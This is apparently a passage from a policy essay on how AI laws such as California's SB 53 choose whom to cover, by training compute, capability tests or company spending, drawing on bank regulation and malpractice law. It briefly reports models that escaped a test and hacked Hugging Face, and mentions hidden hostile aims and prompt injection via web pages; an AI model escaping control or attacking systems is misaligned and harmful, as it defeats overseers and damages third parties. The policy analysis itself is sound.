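"Most" allows exceptions. Another commenter in the thread, Vladimir Nesov, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10²⁶ operations. He also guesses that the newest training methods need only about a third as much compute to reach the same capability. If Fable's first version took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a rival using those methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it. These are an outsider's estimates, but they suggest that the threshold may still cover the strongest models.

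Training one model with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to bring a developer under SB 53. Suppose a company with revenue above $500 million trains nine models with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and one with 3 × 10²⁶. The tenth makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a safety framework. But it must publish a transparency report only when it releases a frontier model, so only one of its ten releases would require one. If it had never trained the tenth model, it would have no duties under SB 53, however capable the other nine were. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may now identify the leading companies better than it identifies their risky models, and it will identify the companies only while they keep training at least one model above it.

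The gap mattered in 2026, when OpenAI's own models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not apply (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blames the law's reliance on the 10²⁶ training-compute threshold. The threshold may not have been the only obstacle, since SB 53 treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it.

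Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers' models to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes it trains more efficiently, though he cannot see their figures. Restricting the change to large developers would answer part of David Sacks's complaint about a 10²⁵ line. But if efficiency really improves sixfold a year, a tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of progress. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

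### How laboratories test for dangerous abilities

A capability threshold starts from an ability that people fear. For example, a laboratory might decide that it needs stronger safeguards once a model can substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The laboratory then looks for tests that would reveal such an ability. Testers may ask the model difficult questions about hazardous biology, have it operate on a simulated computer network, or compare people who use it with people who have only a search engine.

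Evaluators also have to bring out the model's best performance. They give it tools, time and several attempts, and they may undo its refusal training, because refusals reveal little about what it can do. Too little effort makes a model look safer than it is.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's general ability at software work by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. Task length here means METR's estimate of how long a human expert would need. A legislature could in principle use a time horizon as a trigger for duties, but the estimates are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had imposed duties at 24 hours,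 nobody could have told from this estimate whether the law covered the model.

Cotra gives several reasons for the wide interval. The model could complete nearly every task in METR's collection, so the tests could hardly distinguish it from a better one. METR had few long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a human would take.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model's time horizon therefore rises much more easily from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a rule that treated every tenfold rise as the same increase in danger would be wrong.

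In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks, and more open-ended ones that no program can check automatically. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So people still have to devise the harder tests while the models keep improving.

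A statute that named a particular test would soon be out of date because, as Ho and colleagues note, most benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models within months or years. California avoids this by letting each large developer choose its own capability thresholds, but this also lets the company decide how strict to be.

Pretraining loss might offer a steadier measure, because a developer can calculate it exactly without inventing new tasks. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that no laboratory cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but listed drawbacks, and he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. It would therefore miss much the same improvements as a count of pretraining compute.

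### A reason not to look

Ball and Ramakrishnan see a deeper fault in any law that applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. A developer that doesn't test for these capabilities won't learn that the law covers its model. If a worrying result brings audits and months of delay, a company that cares only about its legal position will not test. Less testing would be a serious loss because the public and the government learn most of what they know about these risks from developers.

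It is hard to say how strong this incentive is in practice. The leading laboratories published the results of dangerous-capability tests before any American law required it, so they evidently have other reasons to test, including protecting their reputations and avoiding disasters. But those tests did not automatically bring legal burdens, and laboratories might stop testing voluntarily if tests did.

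Heim and Koessler's sequence removes part of the problem, because compute triggers the duty to test and the developer cannot escape it by staying ignorant. Their idea of precautionary safeguards also gives the developer a reason to test, because a model above the threshold must carry strict safeguards until tests show that it doesn't need them. But the developer also has a reason to test badly, since a few half-hearted attempts without proper tools tend to produce a reassuring result. With error margins as wide as METR's, a weak test may be hard to tell from a strong one. The arrangement would work better if outsiders ran the tests, or at least checked them.

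None of this helps with models below the compute threshold. By Kaplan's figures, these now include some of the most capable models in the world, and under SB 53 a developer with no model above the threshold would have no duty to test them.

Capability triggers can also apply too late. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect dangerous tendencies to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test, so a duty that started only once the laboratory had its results would not have applied in time.

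### The same model in different hands

Even an exact measurement of a model would leave out much of what determines harm. The hospital group, the health start-up and the hobbyist from the earlier cases all run the same model, so the training compute and test score are the same for all three. At the hospital, a clinician may notice a dangerous answer before it reaches the patient. At the start-up, nobody can do this, and the hobbyist has given strangers access to an agent with an email account. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that safety is often a property of the whole system around a model, and that no model is safe in itself.

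Their examples also show how models can be more dangerous in combination. Hundreds of small models working in parallel may pose as much danger as one large model, though each took little compute to train. A developer might have a powerful agent with no knowledge of how to make biological threats, and a weaker model that has this knowledge. Each could pass a test on its own that the two would fail if tested together.

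User numbers give some information about the setting, which is one reason Heim and Koessler suggest considering them alongside compute. But for an open-weight model, even the developer may not know how many users there are. Downloads are a poor substitute, because one download may serve a million people or nobody.

Duties tied to the model apply to the developer before release, which for open weights is the last chance to keep a dangerous capability out of circulation. Tests should therefore cover the model with its refusals removed, with good tools and with far more thinking time than the developer would normally provide, since anyone who downloads it can arrange all of that without the developer's permission.

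## Does a company's size pick out risk better than its models do?

A company can stay outside SB 53 by training each of its models with just under 10²⁶ operations, however capable the models are and however rich the company is. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company instead, with a threshold of $1 billion in spending on advanced AI research, either made in the last calendar year or planned for the current one. The research must aim at models that learn from broad data and can match or surpass typical human thinking across many tasks, so a bank would not qualify by spending heavily on fraud-detection software.

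The $1 billion is only an illustration. A legislature could choose another sum, count only spending on compute, or cover a company that exceeds either of two thresholds. Whatever the sum, including planned spending makes the duties apply sooner. A laboratory that raises $2 billion in January and budgets to spend it that year would have duties immediately, whereas SB 53's test uses revenue from the previous calendar year.

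Ball and Ramakrishnan think a trigger based on the company would need updating much less often than one based on the model. A new training method can make a compute threshold obsolete within months, but the firms at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly. Legislators, most of whom are generalists, can also follow a company's spending more easily than a change in how it trains models. A high spending threshold exempts start-ups and lets the few officials who understand AI concentrate on a few firms.

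The list of leading firms may well be stable, but budgets can grow quickly. If every developer's spending doubled each year, a firm now spending a quarter of the threshold would reach it in two years. A fixed spending threshold would then cover more and more firms behind the frontier, as a fixed compute threshold does when computing gets cheaper. Adjusting a spending threshold is at least simple, since nobody has to decide how to count synthetic data or failed training runs.

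A company trigger also avoids having to define a new model. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, but developers often make models by fine-tuning, combining or adding software to old ones. A report on every small change would be unworkable. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a covered company report at regular intervals on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys. The company would also have to disclose any major decision that could add substantial risk, whether or not it called the result a new model.

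### Risks that no model carries

Some dangers come from how a company runs itself, and testing its models would not reveal them. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that guards a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and builds its own models. They also imagine one that fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages the systems its safety depends on. A developer might also quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

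A law could list the dangerous algorithms, but officials would struggle to describe them in advance, and the description might help the adversary. Internal use raises a similar difficulty. If a developer uses an unreleased model to trade on financial markets, the danger depends partly on the staff, strategies and other software involved. If it uses a model with hidden hostile aims to train other models or watch for intruders, the damage could spread through the whole company.

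These examples make a good case for duties that cover the whole company, but they don't show that spending should decide which companies have those duties. A twenty-person laboratory can also discover a valuable algorithm and lose it to a spy, and it probably has weaker security than a firm that spends $1 billion a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss laws that mix company-based and model-based rules. A law could impose company-wide duties on any developer that has trained at least one model with 10²⁶ operations, or with $100 million worth of compute. Or it could cover only developers that have both a model above the compute threshold and a certain level of yearly spending. The two think such designs would keep many benefits of their approach along with some weaknesses of a model trigger, and could be a sensible step towards a fully entity-based law.

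California's SB 53 is already close to this, because its safety framework must also cover internal use and security. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the law as targeting both the largest developers and the models most likely to pose catastrophic risks.

### Banks, drugs and published weights

In American law, many of a bank's duties depend on features of the bank, such as its size, while a drug company has duties for each drug. Ball and Ramakrishnan attribute the difference to how the risk arises. A bank provides its services continuously, so a failure in its processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little that would make it riskier. Drug development is also slow and changes little from year to year, which gives regulators time to consider each product.

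A company that runs its own model for millions of people has to monitor it continually, much as a bank monitors its business, because users find new ways around the model's restrictions and attackers plant instructions in web pages for AI agents to read. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that when hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies depend on one system, an attack on it could do dramatic harm even if the model has no catastrophic abilities of its own.

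The comparison with banks works less well for an open-weight model. The developer cannot repair published copies, so the quality of its monitoring makes little difference to their safety. The model is more like a drug, except that it cannot be recalled. Most of what the developer can do for safety comes before release, and its budget is a poor guide to how dangerous the model will be. A $1 billion rule would not apply to the low-revenue laboratory that publishes the model in the four invented cases, unless its patron's money pushed its spending over the threshold.

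### Four ways to measure size

A company can be large by one measure and small by another, as three invented examples show. A heavily funded laboratory has 200 staff, earns $20 million a year and spends $1.5 billion on AI research, including $1 billion on compute. A frugal laboratory has 120 staff and the same revenue but spends $150 million, including $100 million on compute. A retailer with 100,000 staff and $40 billion in revenue spends $30 million developing a chatbot, including $5 million on compute.

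The table compares them with California's revenue threshold, Ball and Ramakrishnan's research spending threshold and the European Union's upper limit for medium-sized companies. The compute threshold is hypothetical.

| Company | Revenue above $500 million | AI research above $1 billion a year | Compute spending above $500 million a year | At least 250 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily funded laboratory | No | Yes | Yes | No |
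| Frugal laboratory | No | No | No | No |
| Retailer with a chatbot | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Revenue and headcount miss the heavily funded laboratory, but spending identifies it. None of the four measures identifies the frugal laboratory, even if its model is just as good. The retailer is large by the usual business measures but builds no frontier model.

Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small developers can make hugely influential and potentially risky models, and they add that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. They also warn that general measures of company size can bring in huge firms from other industries that are only trying out AI. SB 53 avoids that problem because it considers revenue only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold.

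A laboratory that spends less could catch up by waiting. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $170 million next year and less than $30 million the year after. A spending threshold would cover the first company to reach the capability but not those that reach it later for less money.

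Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that entity-based rules might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, though they think the rules would still be necessary. For the remaining risks, they write, "we do not have any very good answer." They think a second set of company rules might work while only a few firms had such models, but they doubt that situation would last. Strict limits on using or possessing powerful models could, in their view, threaten personal liberty. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

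Revenue is also a weak measure of risk for open-weight models, because a developer that gives its model away may earn little however many people use it. An article in Lawfare argues that SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold puts responsibility on those with the "most powerful and potentially highest risk systems". But according to the California Assembly's analysis when a committee first added the threshold, the purpose was to spare smaller start-ups an excessive burden. That is a reason to think companies below the threshold would find compliance hard, but not that their models are safe.

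Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company is covered. Bommasani and colleagues describe an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and very few complied. Listed companies publish their revenue, but a private laboratory may not, and a company's reported research spending depends on which salaries and chips it chooses to count. A law that relies on either figure should let officials inspect the accounts.

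### Affiliates, subsidiaries and foreign firms

A developer could try to divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has ways to deal with this. In "veil piercing", a court disregards a company's separate legal identity and holds its owners responsible. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, and labour and banking law have tests for when to treat several firms as one. Such a split would also be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers.

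SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's, which makes it harder for a company to avoid the "large" category by splitting up. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, thinks affiliates could include major investors. A start-up could then count as "large" because of who funds it, although the statute's test is control and an ordinary minority stake may not be enough. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, High-Flyer, and if the two still have the same controlling owner, the fund's revenue would count too. Including it would better reflect what DeepSeek could afford, but revenue from trading shares doesn't measure how safe its models are.

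Company-based duties are also hard to enforce abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording isn't limited to American firms, but an American agency could hardly audit a Chinese laboratory's research budget or check how it vets its staff. A foreign laboratory that publishes its weights may have no office or paying customers in the United States. Salaries also differ between countries, so $1 billion buys more research in some than in others. Model-based rules have one advantage here, because officials can download an open-weight model and test how dangerous it is without the developer's help. By then, however, other people would also have copies.

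### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion line

American bank regulators have long used size to decide which companies face stricter rules. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required stricter standards for bank holding companies (firms that own banks) with at least $50 billion in assets. These standards covered capital, cash reserves and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a crisis. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply the standards to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve then put many of those companies in a tier with lighter requirements.

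Silicon Valley Bank's parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It had about $212 billion in assets when the bank failed on 10 March 2023, below the main line but above the Federal Reserve's lower one. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure found that raising its own line for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion had delayed that supervision by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours for the company fell by more than 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020 while it was growing fast. After it crossed the $100 billion line in 2021, transition periods postponed its first official stress test until 2024, four years later than under the old rules.

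The Federal Reserve also calculated that, under an old rule requiring enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, the company would have been about $8 billion short in December 2022 and $14 billion short in February 2023. But the full rule would have applied because the company had more than $10 billion in foreign exposure, not because of its total assets, so some of the lost protection had never depended on the $50 billion line.

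Stricter rules might not have saved the bank either. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, so another $14 billion could not have covered the withdrawals once the run started. The Federal Reserve thinks tougher requirements might have led managers to take fewer risks earlier, but concedes that managers might instead have kept the company's size or foreign business below the thresholds. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* puts more of the blame on inflation and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rises. The Federal Reserve acknowledges in its review that it is hard to apportion causes from a single event.

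Silicon Valley Bank was vulnerable because a close network of technology firms and investors held large uninsured deposits, and because it had put much of the money into long-term securities that lose value when interest rates rise. Total assets do not reveal either weakness. The Federal Reserve also uses other indicators to set its tiers, including short-term funding and cross-border business. A company's legal form can matter too. Signature Bank, which failed in the same month, had no holding company, so most of the stricter standards did not apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

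A company's growth may cause trouble for AI regulators, as it did for Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors. When the bank crossed the size threshold, a new team of about 20 supervisors took over from about eight and needed time to assess it. The good ratings it had received as a smaller bank also made them slower to downgrade it. An AI laboratory can grow faster than a bank, and it may have no regulator before it crosses a threshold. Light duties for smaller developers, such as SB 53's incident reports, would at least give officials some information about a company before it became large.

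After the failure, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, said stronger standards should apply to more banks and promised to re-examine the rules for those with more than $100 billion in assets (Sagalow, 2023). Congress had changed the asset threshold for stricter rules five years earlier.

### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on many new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and share profits with staff. Large-scale dismissals also become more expensive. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) studied how companies responded, using tax records from 1995 to 2007 for about 200,000 manufacturing firms.

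In most countries, the number of firms falls smoothly as size increases. In France, there is a bulge just below 50 employees and a sudden drop at 50. About 12 per cent of firms with 49 employees stayed the same size for two years running, compared with 4 per cent of firms with 47. The bulge includes unusually productive firms, which would probably have grown without the threshold.

Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this distribution to estimate what the duties cost. If the duties imposed only a fixed cost, firms would bunch below the line, but their numbers would return to the normal curve at larger sizes. They do not, which suggests that the cost rises with every worker. Garicano and colleagues estimate that the duties are equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour above the line, and that the economy loses 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could adjust freely. Much of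 the loss comes from unemployment and from larger firms hiring fewer people. The calculation leaves out wider benefits such as fewer accidents.

Some firms that reported 49 employees may have had more. Garicano and colleagues doubted that false reporting was a major factor, because workers are hard to hide and France employed 2,190 inspectors in 2009. But Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* that a significant proportion of companies deliberately reported fewer employees than they had. Whether a company carried out the duties seemed to depend on the number it declared rather than its actual workforce. A summary of that work, IPP's *Do firms under-report their workforce as having 49 employees*, therefore urges caution about cost estimates that assume full compliance. Garicano and colleagues' own data partly support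 this view, since the jump at 50 was less clear in records of individual workers than in firms' tax returns.

The French evidence is most relevant to low thresholds with many firms nearby, such as Colorado's exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees. Staying under a headcount threshold may be easier for AI companies than it was for French manufacturers. French firms near 50 employees invested more per worker and had their staff work longer hours, and a software company can also have AI agents do some of the work instead of hiring. Bunching seems less likely at a threshold of $1 billion in research spending. Few firms are near it, and a safety report would cost a small fraction of such a budget, so a developer would have little reason to limit its research to avoid one.

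### What size does show

Money and staff make duties easier to carry out. A company that spends $1 billion a year on research can pay for an outside audit and a team to test its models, while the two-person health start-up cannot. Size is also some guide to how many people a failure could affect, especially if the company sells access to its own model, but counting users is more direct. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

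One recommendation is to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. Headcount or revenue makes sense if the aim is to protect start-ups, while tests of what a model can do make more sense if the aim is to prevent misuse. A model that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be just as useful to a criminal whether its developer had ten employees or ten thousand, even if the model was not at the frontier when it was released. A legislature that wants both to protect start-ups and to prevent misuse may need two measures.

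Size is a poor guide to expertise, as Silicon Valley Bank again illustrates. It was one of the country's larger banks and regularly hired consultants to prepare for stricter rules, yet it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. In April 2022, after the bank had breached its own limit on interest-rate risk, managers changed the assumptions in their model instead of reducing the risk.

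## What does the specialist standard in malpractice ask of a less skilled actor?

Unlike a threshold based on revenue or headcount, tort law can take account of what a defendant knows. Medical malpractice law has the most detailed rules for doing this. They build on negligence law's ordinary standard of care, which ignores most differences between people.

In the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the defendant built a haystack near the edge of his land. People warned him repeatedly over five weeks that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the stack, but the hay still ignited by itself, and the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. His lawyer argued that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. Chief Justice Tindal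 replied that liability would then be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual". The defendant had to be as cautious as a person of ordinary prudence, even if his own judgment was poorer.

This is the objective standard, and English and American courts still use it. Berz (2026) gives two reasons for it in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. People can rely on a baseline of reasonable conduct without investigating everyone they meet, and courts need not tailor a duty to each defendant's psychology and experience. English law makes exceptions for children and disabled people but not for adults who are merely inexperienced, so a hobbyist who leaves an AI agent open to strangers cannot defend himself by proving he did his best.

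### More skill, but the same care

An ordinary careful person doesn't know how to remove an appendix, so courts need a different standard for skilled work. The Judicial Council of California's *Standard of Care for Medical Specialists* (2025), a model jury instruction, compares a specialist with other reasonably careful specialists in the same field. The Council cites *Valentine v. Kaiser* (1961) for the point that specialists and general practitioners owe the same degree of care but different amounts of skill. A cardiologist and a family doctor must both pay attention to the patient, but the cardiologist must also recognise things on a heart scan that the family doctor might reasonably miss.

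The rule extends beyond medicine. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Section 299A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) requires anyone who provides services in a "profession or trade" to use the skill and knowledge that members in good standing normally have in similar communities. In *Fantini v. Alexander* (1980), the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court applied section 299A to a karate instructor whose student, after about 20 hours of lessons, was kicked in the head in a demonstration fight.

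Specialists cannot use their narrow training as an excuse either. The New Mexico Supreme Court's *Duty of specialist* (2025), another jury instruction, describes the skill and care they owe as "usually higher than that required of a non-specialist, but it is never lower". The drafting committee had in mind a specialist who treats a common condition outside the specialty and then argues that even a general practitioner's skill is too much to expect. MDedge's *Which Standard of Care?* describes a gynaecologist who failed to consider appendicitis in a woman with fever and abdominal pain, and whose patient's appendix then ruptured. The gynaecologist argued that suspecting a urinary or pelvic problem was appropriate for that specialty, but the patient won.

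### Taking on a specialist's work

New Mexico's instruction applies to doctors who hold themselves out as specialists and undertake to treat a patient in that field. A doctor can also take on the higher standard without claiming the title. In an example from MDedge, an internist (a doctor of general adult medicine) reads patients' X-rays in a community where radiologists normally do so. If the internist misses a tumour, the court will ask what a competent radiologist would have seen, because doing the work amounts to claiming the ability to do it. In *Simpson v. Davis* (1976), a Kansas court likewise compared a general dentist who had performed root canal work with an endodontist, a dentist who specialises in it.

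A less skilled doctor must recognise when a case needs specialist treatment, and should then refer the patient to someone with the skill to provide it. The doctor does not owe specialist treatment to every patient.

The Michigan Supreme Court case *Siirila v. Barrios* (1976) shows how much a failure to refer can matter, and when courts may excuse it. A general practitioner in a small Michigan town treated a baby born almost four months early, weighing about two pounds. He kept the baby on oxygen for weeks, and the baby became blind. The doctor knew that the oxygen concentration should not exceed 40 per cent, but did not know that long exposure added to the risk of blindness. A paediatrician from a larger town would have testified that the oxygen should normally have stopped after two or three days, but the trial judge did not let the jury use his evidence to set the standard of care. The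 jury found for the general practitioner.

The Michigan Supreme Court upheld the verdict, mainly because the paediatrician admitted that he did not know how doctors in the area practised. Three justices added that the general practitioner should not be judged as a specialist, since he had never held himself out as one. They also noted that the baby would almost certainly have died if moved to another city. Two other justices wanted juries to consider whether a general practitioner should reasonably have consulted a specialist, even if no doctor in the area could have handled the case better.

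### Beginners and children

In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a learner driver hit a lamp-post and injured the friend who was teaching her. The English Court of Appeal judged her by the same objective standard as a qualified driver. Lord Denning favoured this rule because it "eliminates the personal equation" (quoted in PolyU's *Nettleship v Weston*).

American courts usually compare a child with a careful child of the same age, intelligence and experience, but not when the child does something dangerous that normally only adults do. In *Stevens v. Veenstra* (1998), a 14-year-old who had skipped four grades was learning to drive so that he could get to college. He had an accident on his first day behind the wheel in a driver's education course. The trial judge told the jury to compare him with other careful minors, and the jury found for the boy. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed the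 verdict.

According to FindLaw's copy of the opinion, the Michigan judges accepted that some activities may justify an allowance for beginners. But when an accident is likely, or the possible harm is great, they thought the law should require basic competence from everyone, including beginners who cannot yet reach it. Otherwise innocent victims would bear the harm beginners cause while learning.

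How courts treat an inexperienced AI deployer may depend on what the AI does. A shopkeeper who installs a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours has a fair claim to some leniency. A hobbyist who gives an agent an email account and the ability to run code, then opens it to strangers, has a much weaker claim. Courts don't have to treat the agent like a car, though, and a judge who saw it as ordinary household software might decide differently.

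### Knowledge that counts against its owner

The objective standard is a minimum, and people who know more than average may have to do more. Under Section 12 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) Torts*, unusual knowledge is one of the circumstances a jury considers when deciding whether somebody acted with reasonable care.

Hackett's *A Review of the Superior Knowledge Rule in Wisconsin* discusses *Dakter v. Cavallino* (2015), in which a car turned left across the path of an articulated lorry and the two collided. The trial judge told the jury to compare the lorry driver with a reasonable lorry driver who held a commercial licence. The jury found the lorry driver 65 per cent responsible and awarded more than $1 million. The Wisconsin Supreme Court approved the comparison but held that the driver still owed only ordinary care. Hackett doubts that this distinction makes much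 difference in practice.

Chief Justice Roggensack thought the instruction was wrong, though harmless. She would let special skills set the standard only in settings that require them, such as an operating theatre. Everyone shares the public road, so she thought every driver should owe the same care. Her view would matter for open-weight models, which experts and amateurs can run on the same kind of home computer. If a court treated these models like a public road, a security engineer who left an agent exposed would owe no more care than a hobbyist. Under the majority's approach, the engineer's training would raise the care expected of him.

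In negligence cases, courts can expect more of someone with extra skill, but they seldom expect less of an unskilled person who has taken on a dangerous task.

### Country doctors and missing equipment

For much of malpractice law's history, American courts lowered the standard for doctors in small towns. *The Elusive Standard of Care* (2017) traces this "locality rule" to *Small v. Howard* (1880), in which a general practitioner in a Massachusetts town of 2,500 people had treated a patient whose wrist was cut to the bone by glass. The state's highest court compared him with ordinary doctors in similar places, who had no chance to gain wider experience, and not with eminent city surgeons.

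The same court abandoned the rule in *Brune v. Belinkoff* (1968). An anaesthetist had given a woman in childbirth a dose that was customary in New Bedford but that other evidence suggested was excessive. She fell getting out of bed and complained of lasting weakness in her leg. The court held specialists to the standard of the average member of their specialty, allowing for the medical resources available to them.

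By then doctors everywhere had similar training and could read the same research. In 2007, 21 states still used some version of the locality rule, and by 2014 the number was believed to be five.

The standard still allows for differences in equipment. In *Hall v. Hilbun*, a patient in Mississippi died of respiratory failure after abdominal surgery. His family argued that the surgeon should have checked on him before going to bed and given the nurses proper instructions. The state's supreme court compared the surgeon with minimally competent surgeons throughout the country who had the same general facilities, services, equipment and options. Under this test, a surgeon could cite the lack of a scanner as a defense, but not ignorance from practicing in a small town. *The Elusive Standard of Care* adds that doctors without the necessary facilities would need to tell their patients so.

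The American Law Institute has kept this allowance in its new Restatement on medical malpractice, which its members approved in May 2024 (American Law Institute, *Torts*, 2024). The Restatement defines reasonable care as what similar providers regard as competent "in the same or similar circumstances" (Nikolic, *Regarded as Competent*, 2026). Those circumstances may include the resources available in the location or practice setting, and anything the provider told the patient or the public about their skill (Healthcare Perspectives Blog, *A New Standard of Care for Medical Liability*, 2025).

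epocrates' *Malpractice* (2025), a summary of a medical journal article on the new standard, notes that a doctor with below-median skill can still be competent. A standard that everyone must meet can therefore be fairly modest. States may adopt the Restatement in part or not at all.

Malpractice law thus separates the two parts of sophistication. Courts make some allowance for a doctor's poor equipment but very little for ignorance.

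### The health start-up and the hospital group

The two founders of the invented health start-up have no medical training, yet their chatbot answers medical questions. If a court followed the cases of the internist and the dentist, being programmers would not excuse them, because they chose to offer a service that normally requires special knowledge. To meet the standard, they could hire a clinician to test the answers, limit the chatbot to simple subjects, or, as a rough equivalent of referral, have it direct users to a doctor or pharmacist before they change a prescription.

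It is less clear whom the court should compare the start-up's founders with. A doctor who, without good reason, told a patient to stop taking a necessary medicine would plainly fall short of the standard of care. The founders would prefer to be compared with a typical seller of health chatbots, who might do no better than they did, but accepting that comparison would let a careless new trade set its own standard.

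The founders might also rely on the opening words of section 299A, "Unless he represents that he has greater or less skill or knowledge". A notice that no doctor has checked the answers is a claim to less skill, and might help against a customer who read it. It would help less if the advertising promised expert advice or the chatbot told a user it was a physician. It would do little against a stranger who never saw it, such as a driver hit by a customer who had stopped taking epilepsy drugs.

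Lack of money is probably a weaker excuse for the start-up than for a country doctor. A patient with an emergency in a remote town may have to accept the local hospital, however poorly equipped it is. Most of the start-up's customers could consult a doctor instead, and nobody needs this company to give health advice. If its founders were doctors and AI safety engineers, the court would expect them to use their expertise, however little money they had.

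A court would compare the hospital group's clinicians with others in their specialties and would also consider its AI team's expertise. Its doctors also have institutional support. Writing about diagnostic AI in English hospitals, Berz argues that a doctor's duty to use or rely on a tool should arise only after the institution has endorsed it and given the doctor meaningful information about how it works. Britain's National Health Service has identified 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of which it considers legally necessary, and two founders cannot easily reproduce that process.

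Under New Mexico's reasoning, a hospital with excellent doctors would still have to take ordinary precautions with its software, such as controlling who can log in. The hospital's expertise may also affect the duties of whoever supplied the model, which the next section discusses.

### No licence, no custom and nobody to refer to

Doctors have to pass examinations and get a licence before treating anyone, which keeps out the worst candidates. Malpractice suits deal with what goes wrong after that. But anyone can deploy an AI model, and for most uses the deployer's competence may not be tested until someone sues.

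American medicine was once in a similar position, with trained and untrained people offering treatment in the same market. *The Elusive Standard of Care* describes how this happened after the states repealed their medical licensing laws during Andrew Jackson's presidency. Malpractice suits had been very rare, but in the middle third of the nineteenth century they became common enough that historians call the period the country's first malpractice crisis. The American Medical Association, founded in 1847, campaigned to bring back licensing and to standardise education and practice.

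Medical malpractice also depends on doctors who can testify about how competent colleagues would have acted. AI deployers have few settled practices for experts to describe. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, since even medicine often lacks a clear custom. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, reports that expert witnesses often have no idea what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did. In the karate case, the expert conceded that other instructors always broke the rule against letting novices fight. The New Jersey judges still found a generally recognised standard, because a standard can exist without everyone following it. A few widely accepted precautions for AI agents, such as requiring a password, could likewise become a standard even if not every deployer followed them.

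Published guidelines could especially help small deployers. Under the new medical Restatement, following an authoritative guideline can support a doctor's defence, but departing from one does not by itself prove negligence. A similar rule for AI would give the start-up something definite to follow without making every departure a breach. The rule's value would depend on who wrote the guideline, since a company's own employees might write a lenient one.

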